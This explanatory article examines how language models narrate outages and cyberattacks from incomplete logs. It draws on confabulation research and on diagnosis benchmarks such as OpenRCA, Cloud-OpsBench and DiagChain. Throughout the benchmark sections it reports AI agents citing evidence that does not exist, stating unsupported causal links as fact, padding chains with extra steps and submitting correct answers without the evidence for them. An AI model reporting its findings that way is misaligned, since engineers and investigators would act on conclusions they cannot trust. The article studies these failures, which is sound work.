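# How language models fill gaps when they narrate events from incomplete evidence

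## Events, links and gaps in a timeline

A causal timeline is an account of what happened, in what order, and which events led to which others. Engineers write one after a computer system fails, security teams after a break-in, and police officers after an arrest. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write them too. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It may work from material that someone pastes into a chat, or it may act as an AI agent, using tools step by step to do things like search logs or run code.

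A timeline is based on records. A record is any preserved trace of an event, such as a log line, a measurement, a message or a recording. Engineers use the word telemetry for the logs, measurements and request traces that a computer system records about itself. Records almost never cover everything, so whoever writes the timeline has to infer some of it. This is a normal part of investigation, and without it an inquiry would seldom find the cause of anything. An inference becomes a problem when the records do not support it, or when it is reasonable but stated as confidently as the facts around it, so the reader cannot tell the two apart.

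### Nine minutes without a checkout

An invented example makes the parts easier to see. An online shop runs a checkout service, which stores its orders in a database, and the database accepts only a fixed number of connections at a time. One morning the shop has this log:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 09:58 | Version 2.4 of the checkout service goes live |
| 10:02 | Database connections reach their limit |
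| 10:03 | Checkout returns errors |
| 10:03–10:11 | No database log exists |
| 10:11 | An engineer restarts the database |
| 10:12 | The errors stop |

A model that has to explain the outage from this log might write:

> At 09:58 the team deployed version 2.4 of the checkout service. The new version leaked database connections, which exhausted the database by 10:02 and broke checkout a minute later. At 10:11 an engineer restarted the database, which cleared the leak and restored service.

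(A program leaks connections when it opens them and fails to close them.) An experienced engineer might write this paragraph, and it might be right, but it mixes several kinds of statement. It describes five observed events, meaning events that a supplied record directly shows. Their order comes from the timestamps and holds as long as the clocks on the different machines agree, which is worth checking when entries are only a minute apart. The paragraph also asserts causal links, almost entirely through the verbs "leaked", "exhausted", "broke", "cleared" and "restored". The timeline also has gaps, which the paragraph does not mention.

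Sorted clause by clause, it looks like this:

| Clause | Observed event | Inferred link |
|---|---|---|
| The team deployed version 2.4 | Deployment, 09:58 | None |
| It leaked connections, which exhausted the database | Connection limit, 10:02 | Deployment to exhaustion |
| and broke checkout a minute later | Errors begin, 10:03 | Exhaustion to errors |
| An engineer restarted the database | Restart, 10:11 | None |
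| which cleared the leak and restored service | Errors stop, 10:12 | Restart to recovery |

An inferred link is a causal or temporal relationship that the narrator concludes exists but no single record shows. The three here differ a good deal in strength. The link from connection exhaustion to errors is the strongest. A checkout that cannot get a connection cannot store an order, and the errors began within about a minute of reaching the connection limit. If the log had kept the error messages and they had mentioned a missing connection, hardly anyone would dispute the link. The link from restart to recovery is decent. Restarting a database drops every open connection, so it would help whatever the cause. But the database log is missing for the eight minutes before the restart, and whatever was holding the connections could have finished on its own at about the same time.

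The link from deployment to exhaustion is the weakest, but it is the one used to identify the root cause, the first fault from which the other failures in the incident followed. The propagation path, the chain of components through which a fault spread from its root cause to the visible symptom, also depends on this link. Here the path supposedly runs from the new checkout code to the database and back to the checkout page. The log records the two events, four minutes apart, but contains nothing about a leak.

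Suppose the shop's calendar also shows a sales report scheduled for 10:00 that reads from the same database. The log has no entry about this job. If it ran and opened many connections, it would explain the limit at 10:02 about as well as the deployment does. Everything after 10:02 would look the same, because the restart would have cut off the report just as it would have cut off a leak. Perhaps both contributed: the new version used a few more connections than the old one, and the report took the rest.

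A list of the programs holding connections at 10:02 would almost settle which explanation is right. A connection count from 09:59, after the deployment and before the job was due, would help a little. So would entries from after 10:12, when the log stops. No entry shows anyone withdrawing version 2.4, so it was presumably still running, and a leak that used up the database's connections in four minutes should have done so again by about 10:16 if customers kept arriving at the same rate.

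A statement is grounded when the narrator's records justify it. This log justifies "connections ran out four minutes after version 2.4 went live" but not "version 2.4 used up the connections". The grounded answer to what did use them up is "cannot be determined", which is a justified abstention because the records leave the matter open. The same answer would be evasion if the file included the list of connections. Between asserting and abstaining, a narrator can write that running out of connections "very probably" caused the errors. Such statements are judged by their calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the statements turn out true.

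### Three faults, one of them invisible

The crudest fault is an invented event. The model might write that the database crashed at 10:06, inside the stretch for which no database log exists. A reader who goes back to the log will find no such entry. (The missing log means that a crash at 10:06 could have happened; the model had no grounds for reporting one.)

Wrong links between real events are harder to catch. Suppose the sales report caused the outage, but the model's paragraph attributes it to version 2.4. All five events in the paragraph are real and their times are correct, so a reader who checks each one against the log will find no error. The team will then probably withdraw version 2.4, consider the matter closed, and have the same outage the next time the report runs.

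Finally, suppose that version 2.4 did leak connections. The same paragraph, word for word, is now true, but the log supports it no better than before. An unsupported link is a link stated as fact that the supplied records do not justify, whether or not it is true. A true one still counts as a fault because the narrator was right by luck, and readers can't tell that from the text. Imagine a hundred outages with logs like this one, half caused by deployments and half by scheduled jobs. A model that always blames the deployment will be right fifty times, and its fifty correct accounts will read exactly like its fifty wrong ones. Anyone who grades the model only on whether it names the true cause will give those fifty correct accounts full marks. In a single case, an unsupported link makes an open question look settled, so no one investigates the scheduled job.

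Philosophers of memory have had the same difficulty with confabulation, in which people fill gaps in memory with invented material without meaning to deceive. Most definitions require the invented material to be false, but Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, objects that a confabulation can be true by accident. In one of his examples, a patient who has no access to the facts of his own life happens to give his correct age when asked. In another, on little or no evidence, a hypochondriac seems to remember having had thyroid cancer, and did have it, though no doctor ever found it.

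Some theorists conclude that confabulation is distinguished by a lack of justification. Bernecker also rejects this view, since he thinks that genuine memories can be unjustified and confabulations justified. He holds that a confabulation lacks the right causal history, because what the person seems to remember does not properly depend on an earlier representation of the event. The definition of an unsupported link stays closer to the view he rejects, because a timeline's records can be inspected, while a memory's history usually can't. But his idea of dependence suggests a test for timelines, which is whether the account would have been different if the facts had been different. An account based on the checkout log fails this test. The log reads the same whether the deployment or the job used up the connections, so a model working from it would have blamed version 2.4 in both cases.

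### Where the word comes from

The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff first described confabulation, in patients with amnesia, according to the review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*. In 1901 Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished a spontaneous, dream-like kind from what he called confabulation of embarrassment, in which the patient fills a gap in memory, often with real memories moved to the wrong time. Later writers noticed that questions tend to prompt this second kind, which is now usually called provoked confabulation.

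*Stranger than Fiction* describes a patient it calls Henry, who has damage to the frontal part of his brain. Henry says, correctly, that he is married and has four children. Asked how long he has been married, he says four months, though it has been 30 years. Asked how he can have four children after four months, he says that they are adopted, which is untrue. He is sincere throughout. The adoption serves only to reconcile his earlier mistake with the fact that he has four children. The model does something similar in the checkout account when it says the restart "cleared the leak". It inferred a leak to explain the exhaustion, then used that leak to explain the recovery.

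Such stories can be hard for a listener to spot. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a patient, MG, who was waiting for a brain scan. He told the radiologist that he was there because he had come to the hospital with a friend, whose neurologist noticed that MG had problems of his own. The friend did not exist. The radiologist suspected nothing and, without knowing the facts, had little reason to, since the story explained everything the radiologist could see.

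The more common word for a language model's fabrications is "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and that language models have no sensory experiences. "Confabulation" describes producing plausible detail without implying perception, though they concede that fewer people know the word. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, add that it is less stigmatising for people who hallucinate, and that it also covers what healthy people do when they retell things. They grant that both words come from psychiatry and make a machine sound like a person. The comparison with people probably should not be taken far. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, hold that the observable behaviour is similar, since both people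 and models fill gaps and tend towards a coherent story, but that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses "confabulation" only for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. By that standard, a model that blamed version 2.4 on every run would not be confabulating, and neither would one that blamed it correctly. The term "confabulated coherence" is broader because it doesn't require claims to be wrong or arbitrary. It means the smoothness that an account gains from unsupported links presented as observed, and it describes the text regardless of what happened inside the narrator.

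Some evidence suggests that fabrication and story-likeness go together. Sui and colleagues used a classifier to score how story-like conversational replies were, from 0 to 1. In a data set called FaithDial, replies labelled as hallucinated averaged 0.620 and truthful ones 0.518. In another, HaluEval, the difference was much smaller, 0.655 against 0.638. More story-like replies were also more coherent, but the relationship was very weak. People, not models, wrote the original FaithDial replies.

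Psychologists have studied how people fill gaps in stories for about a century. In experiments at Cambridge in the 1910s, published in his 1932 book *Remembering*, Frederic Bartlett had people read a Native American story, "War of the Ghosts", and write it out from memory about 15 minutes later and again after longer intervals. The story is disjointed and explains little. Readers changed seal hunting to fishing, dropped or explained away what puzzled them, and joined up disconnected events. *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (Wagoner, 2015) reports that Bartlett compared them to viewers of a silent film who supply its missing explanatory captions without realising it. Several later attempts to reproduce his findings failed, but Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed his procedure closely and again found that distortion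 grew with delay. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, measured a related effect. Their students read short stories about routines, such as a visit to the doctor, that left out many of the usual steps. Twenty minutes later, between 19% and 31% of the actions the students recalled were steps of the routine that the story had not mentioned. In a second experiment, students rated how sure they were that they had read a given sentence, from 1 (sure they had not) to 7 (sure they had). Ratings averaged about 5.5 for sentences they had read, between 3.9 and 4.8 for unstated steps of the routine, and about 1.8 for false sentences from outside the routine.

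The false sentences in that test typically paired a character or a place with an action from elsewhere in the stories, and were plausible enough on their own. So the students were misled by a step that the routine called for, not by just anything that sounded reasonable.

People also tend to remember events in an order closer to the usual one. Bower and colleagues had 12 students study lists of actions in which a few were out of their usual place, then rebuild the order from shuffled cards. On average, the students moved the misplaced actions about 48% of the way back to their usual positions. An earlier attempt, with every action scrambled, found no such shift because the students remembered that the list had been jumbled. Outages also have a usual order, in which someone deploys new code, something breaks, someone restarts it, and it recovers. The checkout log fits that routine very well,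 but the routine doesn't include anything like the 10:00 job.

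## Cloud outages: a correct cause with an unsupported path

The shop's outage involved one service and one database. Larger sites run dozens or hundreds of small programs, called microservices, that call one another over a network. A single click may trigger a long chain of these calls. Online Boutique, a demonstration shop that researchers often use for experiments, has 11 microservices, including ones for checkout, payment and shipping. TrainTicket, a demonstration booking site, has about 50.

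A fault in such a system usually spreads along the calls between services. When a service slows down, the services that call it have to wait, and so do the services that call those. Requests pile up and time out, and many programs then retry, which adds load to the service that was already slow. Faults can also spread between services that never call each other. If two services share a machine and one uses up the machine's memory, the other slows down too.

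The component that raises the most alarms is therefore often several steps away from the root cause. A database that has stopped accepting changes may log one short refusal per attempt, while every service that depends on it reports errors, slow responses and failed retries. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case on TrainTicket. Customers report that payments are failing. The payment service depends on the order service, whose logs show that the database is rejecting new entries because it has become read-only. An agent has to look up what the payment service depends on before it has any reason to open those logs.

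Older test sets mostly lacked this difficulty. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, wrote a deliberately crude rule that counts alerts and picks the service with the most as the cause. On one set of 30 failures, the rule's first guess was right 83% of the time, while a published method's was never right. Published methods beat the rule on some sets, in one case by 99% to 81%. The rule worked because the faulty service usually had the most prominent symptoms. The researchers then built a harder set, on which 11 published methods averaged 21% and the best reached 37%.

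### Faults with a known origin

Grading a diagnosis requires knowing what really happened. That is hard with real outages, because the engineers' own report is also built from incomplete records. Researchers avoid this problem with fault injection. They deliberately break a chosen part of a test system and save the telemetry, so they already know the root cause.

Knowing what caused an outage doesn't establish how the cause led to it, though. For *OpenRCA*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 335 failures with 68 gigabytes of telemetry, and the best model they tested solved 11.34% of the failures. The benchmark graded only the final cause, so a lucky guess earned full marks, as in the hundred imaginary outages.

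In June 2026, a partly overlapping group released a successor, *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which labels the steps between the cause and the symptom as well as the cause itself. Its labeling method, PAVE, works forward from the injected fault to its effects, whereas an investigator would have to work backward from the symptoms.

Tracing an outage forward from a known cause takes less inference than working backward from the failure. If researchers had planted a connection leak in version 2.4 of the shop's software themselves, they would start from the leak and check whether the checkout service held more and more connections after 09:58, then whether the database reached its limit, then whether checkout began to fail. At each step, they would only need to check whether a particular component changed after the one before it. Someone who starts from the failed checkouts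 has to choose among everything that could have caused them, including the 10:00 sales report. Working forward still takes some inference, because a component might change at the right moment for an unrelated reason, but comparing the outage with normal operation helps to rule that out.

A published data set, *OpenRCA2 v1 (500 cases, 2026-05-02 snapshot)* (2026), appears to contain the benchmark's cases. Each case includes telemetry from before and during the fault, and a graph of how the fault spread between services. Of the 500 cases, 314 come from TrainTicket, 132 from a hotel reservation system and 54 from a third demonstration system. The longest path in a case averages about three and a half services, and the maximum is nine. The data set excludes cases without a usable graph, so the benchmark contains only outages whose spread someone could reconstruct.

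### Nearly one in five without a path

Fang and colleagues tested 11 of the most capable models of the time as agents. On average, the agents named the exact set of root causes in 20.7% of cases. They named at least one correct service in 76.0%, and in 61.5% they also connected that service to the observed symptom by a verified path.

The first two figures differ so much partly because some cases have more than one root cause. In one case from the hotel system, the researchers broke the "geo" and "profile" services together. An agent that names only "geo", or names both and adds a third that isn't a root cause, has found a correct service but not the exact set. The 76.0% figure is therefore generous, and an agent can improve its chances of including a correct service by naming several.

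The gap between 76.0% and 61.5% is 14.5 percentage points, so in about 19% of the answers that included a correct service, the agent did not connect that service to the symptom by a path the fault had taken. Fang and colleagues call these ungrounded diagnoses. An engineer who received one would look in the right place, but might repair the wrong thing there or rule out another service that the fault had also damaged.

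This count may overstate the number of lucky guesses, because some agents may have checked a step and left it out of the answer, or described the route more coarsely than the reference path does. It may also miss some, because an agent can guess a path correctly. Services call one another in a fairly fixed pattern, so an agent that has found the right service can often fill in the rest from the layout of the system, especially when a typical path has only three services. Such links would be true but unsupported, and the 61.5% may include a good number of them.

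### Failures in the reasoning

A path score doesn't measure how an agent arrived at its path. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, a University of Waterloo study published in January, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning step by step. They ran six open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, a total of 48,000 times on 300 faults from two test systems. The models were Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3, two sizes of Qwen 3, Command R+ and a reduced version of DeepSeek-R1.

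The researchers simplified the task by using ordinary software to pick the alerts out of the telemetry and providing a map of which components call, contain or host which others. A model had to return three ranked hypotheses, each with a faulty component, a type of fault, a propagation path and a justification. In some runs it received everything at once and answered in one pass. In others it worked as an agent and used tools to look things up on the map, either choosing each step as it went (ReAct) or making a plan first (Plan-and-Execute). Even so, the best model, the larger Qwen 3, named the right component and fault type in its first hypothesis in only 31% of cases on the easier system and 3.5% on the harder one. Random guessing would have been right in about 2% and 0.1% of cases.

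From a sample of 170 outputs, the researchers drew up a list of 16 kinds of reasoning failure. Four of them bear directly on timelines. Riddell (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, a master's thesis on the same study, gives the share of runs that contained each one:

| Failure | What the model does | One pass | ReAct | Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | Cites an alert, measurement or log entry that is not in the evidence | 51.8% | 44.1% | 45.1% |
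| Insufficient evidence | Rests a specific claim on real evidence that is too weak or too general for it | 85.3% | 85.1% | 69.8% |
| Wrong temporal order | Blames an event that came after its supposed effect | 26.3% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| Spurious causation | Claims a causal link that neither the alerts nor the map supports | 83.9% | 72.5% | 60.2% |

The invented crash at 10:06 in the shop example is a case of fabricated evidence. The researchers illustrate wrong order with a model that blames memory trouble starting at 12:15 on a background save that began at 12:20. Their example of spurious causation is a model that blames a slow shipping service on heavy disk use by a machine the service does not run on. They did not penalise speculation that was plausible and consistent with the alerts and the map, so the high figures don't come from treating all inference as error.

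The Plan-and-Execute column looks better than it probably is. Two of the smaller models broke down in more than three-quarters of their runs under that scheme, and a run that ends early gives a model fewer chances to make a bad claim.

Riddell and colleagues also used a language model to count the failures. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 definitions, examples and a written procedure, and had it label 3,073 runs. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 runs, about 1%, and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is good support for the labels of common failures, but 30 runs are too few to show much about the rare ones.

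The procedure biases the figures in both directions. GPT-5 searched the alerts up to three times for each piece of evidence a model cited and recorded a fabrication if it found no match, so it would count a real alert it overlooked as fabricated. It stopped checking a hypothesis after finding a fabrication, so any spurious links there went uncounted. A run counted as having a failure if any of its three hypotheses did, and the models had to supply three even when the evidence pointed to one. The instructions also mention the true cause as background, so GPT-5 apparently had the answer and may have graded accounts that reached it more leniently. The 85% figure is the share of runs in which GPT-5 judged at least one hypothesis to be weakly supported, and the share of individual claims with weak support could be much lower.

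These failures are less reliable signs of a wrong answer than one might expect. The researchers compared runs with and without each failure and found four others that were stronger signs: settling too early on one suspect, repeating the same steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a claim that later evidence contradicted. When any of these was present, correct answers were at least 15 percentage points less common. Fabricated evidence, wrong order and spurious causation were all weaker signs, and insufficient evidence was even associated with more correct answers. The researchers attribute this to their scoring, which counted a run as correct if any of its three hypotheses was right and as flawed if any of them was flawed. A run with a sound first hypothesis and a flawed third one added as padding would therefore count as both correct and flawed.

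The paths show more plainly that a model can find the right cause without tracing a possible route from it. On the easier system, the smaller Qwen 3 working as a ReAct agent got the component and fault type right in its first hypothesis in 27% of cases, but gave a possible path in only 1%. So in about a quarter of all cases it found the cause but described a route that did not fit the map, though some of these paths may have failed for skipping a single component. It had consulted the map in only 23.4% of its ReAct runs across the two systems, and otherwise had to guess. Llama 3.3 did the opposite under Plan-and-Execute. It gave a possible path in 72% of cases and the right cause in 23%, so in at least roughly half of all cases it traced a possible route from the wrong cause. The researchers' path score tests only whether the connections exist, not whether the fault travelled along them,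 so a high score shows only that the model's story could have happened.

When the researchers withheld request traces from the telemetry, path scores usually rose, by as much as 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. They noticed that models given the traces focused on the calls recorded in them and neglected other connections, such as shared machines.

### Evidence the scorer did not expect

Another way to test grounding is to check what an agent read, regardless of what it writes. Wang and colleagues do this in Cloud-OpsBench, which grew from 452 cases to 754 in its November 2026 version. They inject each fault into a live system run by Kubernetes, software many companies use to manage their services. After confirming that the fault has taken effect, they save what the diagnostic tools would show. Every agent investigates the same saved outage and chooses its own queries, so the researchers have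 a full list of the evidence each one obtained.

Across 11 models, agents correctly named both the faulty component and the type of fault in 59% of cases on Online Boutique and 49% on TrainTicket. The best models scored 78% and 68%. GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis with incomplete evidence in 33.1% of all Online Boutique cases and 29.4% of all TrainTicket cases. Since no model scored higher than 78% and 68%, those cases must make up at least 42% of GPT-5's correct diagnoses on Online Boutique and at least about 43% on TrainTicket. Wang and colleagues read individual investigations and found agents that had submitted the right answer without tracing the failure to the affected service, or without running the check that would have confirmed it. Coding agents also reach correct fixes by chaotic or unverified steps, in between 0.5% and 23.2% of the runs that pass their tests, depending on the model,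 according to research cited in *DataTrace* (2026).

A score like this can be unfair to the agent. In the read-only database example, suppose the scoring requires an agent to open the order service's logs. An agent that instead inspects the database's settings and finds it in read-only mode has established the same fact, perhaps more directly. It could still get zero for evidence if its commands are compared with an expert's, because a strict path score measures how closely the agent imitated that one expert.

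The current version of Cloud-OpsBench largely avoids this. It specifies the facts that an agent must establish, accepts alternative evidence for them, and lets the agent establish independent facts in any order. GPT-5's figures come from this more lenient scoring, which makes them harder to dismiss, although it accepts only the alternatives that someone thought of in advance. I expect the remaining unfairness to be smaller than the gap, but I can't confirm that from the published totals.

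"Incomplete" also covers both an agent that skipped one last confirming check, as a busy engineer might, and one that looked at almost nothing and guessed. The agents returned only a component and a fault type, with no account of the outage. The benchmark therefore measures how often a model gives the right answer without the evidence to explain it, but not whether the model would admit the gap in a written timeline or fill it with plausible steps.

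### Stronger models, different tools

The Waterloo models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and GPT-5 came out in 2025, so the best current models would probably have lower error rates. Scores on the original OpenRCA have risen from 11.34% to the 34.9% that LLM Stats lists for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, although they measure only the final cause.

There is some evidence that models differ less in the kinds of errors they make than in their scores. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) cites a study that ran five models through the full OpenRCA benchmark and sorted their failures into 12 types. The most common types appeared in both weaker and stronger models, and better prompts alone did not eliminate them.

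The software around a model matters too. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports that simple set-ups, which let a model explore the telemetry freely, beat agents designed specifically for diagnosis. Wang and colleagues kept the model fixed (GLM-5.1) and varied the set-up around it. Accuracy hardly changed, but the share of cases with complete evidence varied substantially. Someone choosing on accuracy alone might have picked the set-up that least often had complete evidence. Using more computation did not reliably improve either measure. Some designers therefore take evidence-gathering away from the model, as in *EviRCA* (2026), where ordinary code extracts the evidence and the model only reasons about it.

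### Causes missing from the record

All of this assumes that the telemetry contains enough to find the cause, and sometimes it doesn't, even when the researchers know the cause. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* gives three examples from the original benchmark. In one, the injected fault is high memory use on a database server, but memory stands at about 98% before, during and after the injection, so nothing marks the start of a fault. In another, the official answer is a full disk on one web server, but 13 components behave abnormally and many of them look worse. In the third, the supposedly overloaded server looks almost identical to its twin, and its response times improve during the incident. Traversal sells its own diagnosis software, so it has an interest in the benchmark looking bad, and three cases aren't enough to tell how common the problem is. But the examples are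 specific enough for anyone with the data to check, and the first is hard to dispute if the memory readings are as described.

The grounded answer in such a case is "cannot be determined", but the original OpenRCA gives no credit for it. An agent that blamed the database server anyway, perhaps because database servers often run short of memory, could score full marks even though the telemetry does not support the link. A low score can also mislead, since flaws in the benchmark may cause some of the failures.

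Later benchmarks deal with this by screening their cases. Fang and colleagues (2025) kept only 1,430 of 9,152 injections for their benchmark, because many of the faults had no effect that a user would notice. A visible effect doesn't guarantee an identifiable cause, so *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) also uses expert review. It injects each fault several times and uses software to pick out possible evidence. Three engineers judge that evidence separately, and a senior engineer settles their disagreements. The label records what an expert should be able to observe in the data, regardless of what the injection command was meant to do.

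Screening makes the labels fairer, but it also removes outages for which the model should have abstained, and many real outages are of this kind. A model loses no points on a screened benchmark for always naming a cause. The Waterloo instructions went further by requiring three candidate causes for every outage, however little the alerts showed.

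## Cyberattacks rebuilt from scattered logs

An investigator looking into a cyberattack usually starts from a single alert, such as a warning that an office computer has contacted a malicious address, and works backward to find out how the attacker got in. The finished account lists the steps in order. For example, someone clicked a link in an email, and then an outsider signed in to that person's account. Each step should be supported by records, which come from different machines. The mail server logged the email, the sign-in service logged the sign-in, and the computer's own logs list the programs that ran and the files they accessed.

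Identifiers link most of the records in such a chain. Two records belong together if they name the same account, file or network address, or if one lists the other's process (a running program) as its parent. Most records have nothing to do with the attack, and some that would matter are missing because the company deleted old logs to save space, nobody set up the machine to keep them, or the attacker erased them, which doesn't happen in an ordinary outage.

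If an investigator misidentifies how the attacker got in, the company fixes the wrong weakness and the attack recurs. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SherAgent*, collected more than 10,000 serious alerts at a large internet company and closely examined a random sample of 596. About 40% of them kept recurring, which they take as a sign that earlier investigations had missed the entry point. They had deliberately collected cases that the company's older tool handled badly, so the share among all alerts is probably lower.

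### Three noise levels and five measures

In *DiagChain*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can rebuild such chains and where they go wrong. They took 23 units of source material from public collections: 13 attacks on Linux machines, eight incidents in company and cloud systems, and two days of events from Windows machines. Each unit appears at three noise levels. The clean version has only the records behind the attack, the noisy version adds some background activity, and the raw version covers a wider stretch of the original logs. One small attack has 2 records when clean, 14 when noisy and 258 when raw. The resulting 69 cases contain 849 reference steps, between 2 and 68 per case. Only about 12% of the records support a reference step.

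One of the researchers checked every reference step against its source and found nothing to correct, but nobody labelled the cases independently. The reference also contains some inference. In the small attack just mentioned, someone sends a web server a request containing a database command. The reference answer has two steps, that the attacker sent the request and that the server ran the command, and it gives the same two records for both. Those records show only the request, so the second step is an inference, though a probable one.

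To score a chain, a program pairs the agent's steps with reference steps according to the records they share, and computes five measures:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Finding | Share of reference steps for which the agent saw at least one supporting record |
| Grouping | How closely the agent's sorting of records into steps matches the reference |
| Ordering | Share of all pairs of matched steps that are in the reference order |
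| Grounding | Overlap between the records cited for a step and those the reference lists, averaged over matched steps |
| Attribution gap | Share of the relevant records the agent saw but cited nowhere in its final chain |

To score grouping, the program takes each record and compares the records the agent grouped with it to those the reference groups with it. Merging two steps lowers precision and splitting one lowers recall, and the score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The grounding score is also a harmonic mean, but it covers only matched steps, so it does not fall when the agent adds a step with no counterpart in the reference.

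### Lost records and misplaced steps

The researchers ran five models as agents, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, and sorted every reference step by the first check it failed. GPT-5.5 did best. It completed 39.6% of the 849 steps without a failure, and the other configurations completed between 11.5% and 28.2%. (Stronger models have come out since.)

The most common failure of the two smaller models, Qwen-3-32b and Llama 4 Scout, was not using evidence they had already seen. In 39% and 44% of steps respectively, they had seen a supporting record but didn't cite it anywhere in their chain. The larger models did this in less than 12% of steps. Their most common failure was ordering, which affected 31% to 41% of steps.

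A step reaches the ordering check only after passing the earlier checks. More of the larger models' steps got that far, so their ordering failures don't show that they are worse at ordering. Of the steps that reached the check, GPT-5.5 failed on 44%, Qwen on 45%, and the other four configurations on about 60%.

The check is also strict, because a step fails if it is out of order relative to any other matched step. Liu and colleagues describe a nine-step email fraud in which GPT-5.5 found all nine records on its first turn and cited each of them exactly once. In the reference, sign-ins from two suspicious addresses come before a password spray, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. GPT-5.5 put the spray first. It still had 34 of the 36 pairs of steps (94.4%) in the right order, but three of the nine steps failed. The 39.6% figure therefore understates how much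 of a typical chain was right.

The misplaced step still changes the story. The model put the password spray before the sign-ins, which suggests that the attacker guessed a password and then used it. In the reference order the sign-ins came first, so the attacker already had a way in, perhaps through the link the victim had clicked earlier. The model may have switched to the more familiar sequence, much as Bower's students moved misplaced actions back to their usual positions, though a single case can't establish that. The agent had a tool for checking the order of events but submitted on its second turn without using it. Alerts can also lag behind the activity they report, so even the reference order is somewhat uncertain.

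The table shows how the strongest model and one of the smaller ones performed on longer chains (16 or more steps, compared with 2 to 5 for short ones) and on raw logs. Higher scores are better, except for the attribution gap, which should be low.

| Model and cases | Finding | Grouping | Ordering | Grounding | Attribution gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short, clean | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
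| GPT-5.5, long, clean | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.5, long, raw | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-3-32b, short, clean | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Qwen-3-32b, long, clean | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Qwen-3-32b, long, raw | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.82 |

Noise mostly makes the right records harder to find. Across all chain lengths, noise reduced the share of steps Qwen completed from 22.6% on clean logs to 8.5% on raw ones. GPT-5.5's share barely changed, from 38.2% to 38.9%, because it missed more records on the raw logs but had fewer ordering failures.

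Long chains hurt Qwen more than they hurt GPT-5.5. On long clean chains, Qwen saw evidence for 86% of the steps but left 59% of the relevant records out of its answer. In one 47-step case it submitted seven steps, and Llama submitted three. GPT-5.5 had better grounding on long chains than on short ones, probably more because of the sources than because of length. Nearly all the short chains come from the Linux collection, where one step may depend on several low-level records, while the long ones come from alerts and Windows events.

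### What a citation rule lets through

Liu and colleagues also designed the agents' workflow to keep unsupported steps out of the answer. An agent has up to 15 turns. On each turn, it can search the records, look up everything about an account or a machine, read a particular record or check the order of events. It keeps a draft chain throughout, in which every step cites the identifiers of the records that support it.

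When the agent submits, a program checks that each step cites at least one record the agent has actually seen. If any step fails this check and the agent has turns left, the program converts the submission into another search, using the claims, names and times in the unsupported steps. At the end, the model revises its chain once more. The program then deletes citations to records the agent never saw and removes any step left without a citation, along with its links. It never adds, rewords or reorders steps.

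This rule would probably reject the invented database crash at 10:06 in the shop example, since no record of a crash exists to cite. The crash could still pass if the agent cited an unrelated record, because the program doesn't check whether a record supports the step. The rule also doesn't prevent padding. For one two-step attack, DeepSeek-V4-Pro submitted 48 steps, all of which had passed. Some of the extra steps may describe real attacker activity that the reference leaves out, but it is unlikely that all of them do.

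False links between real events pass checks most easily. The claim that version 2.4 used up the database connections could cite the deployment at 09:58 and the connection limit at 10:02. The agent has seen both records, but neither shows that the deployment caused the connections to run out. Agents can label a link "enables" or "uses output of", but the reference links used for scoring mostly record which event came next, and Liu and colleagues say that their ordering measure is about time and not verified causes. A chain with every event in the correct place but several wrong causes could therefore get full marks.

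The workflow helps with what it covers. On 12 cases with GLM-5.2, ordering rose from 0.76 with a search-only agent to 0.94 with the workflow, and the attribution gap fell from 0.31 to 0.05, though grouping got slightly worse. Allowing more time did not substitute for the workflow. In a separate test on 24 cases, raising the limit from 15 to 25 turns increased finding from 74% to 82% but lowered ordering from 94% to 89%.

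A claim can lack support without conflicting with the evidence, as work on phone evidence shows. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) broke six model-written reports into 612 claims and compared them with evidence that people had reviewed. They judged 163 claims unsupported and only four contradicted, so an examiner who looked only for contradictions would have missed nearly all of these faulty claims. Citations were also unreliable. Gemini got 168 of its 189 required citations right, Qwen 145 of 189, and Llama none of 135. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), which covers AI agent logs, counts an identifier as a citation only if the investigator can tie it to a particular record.

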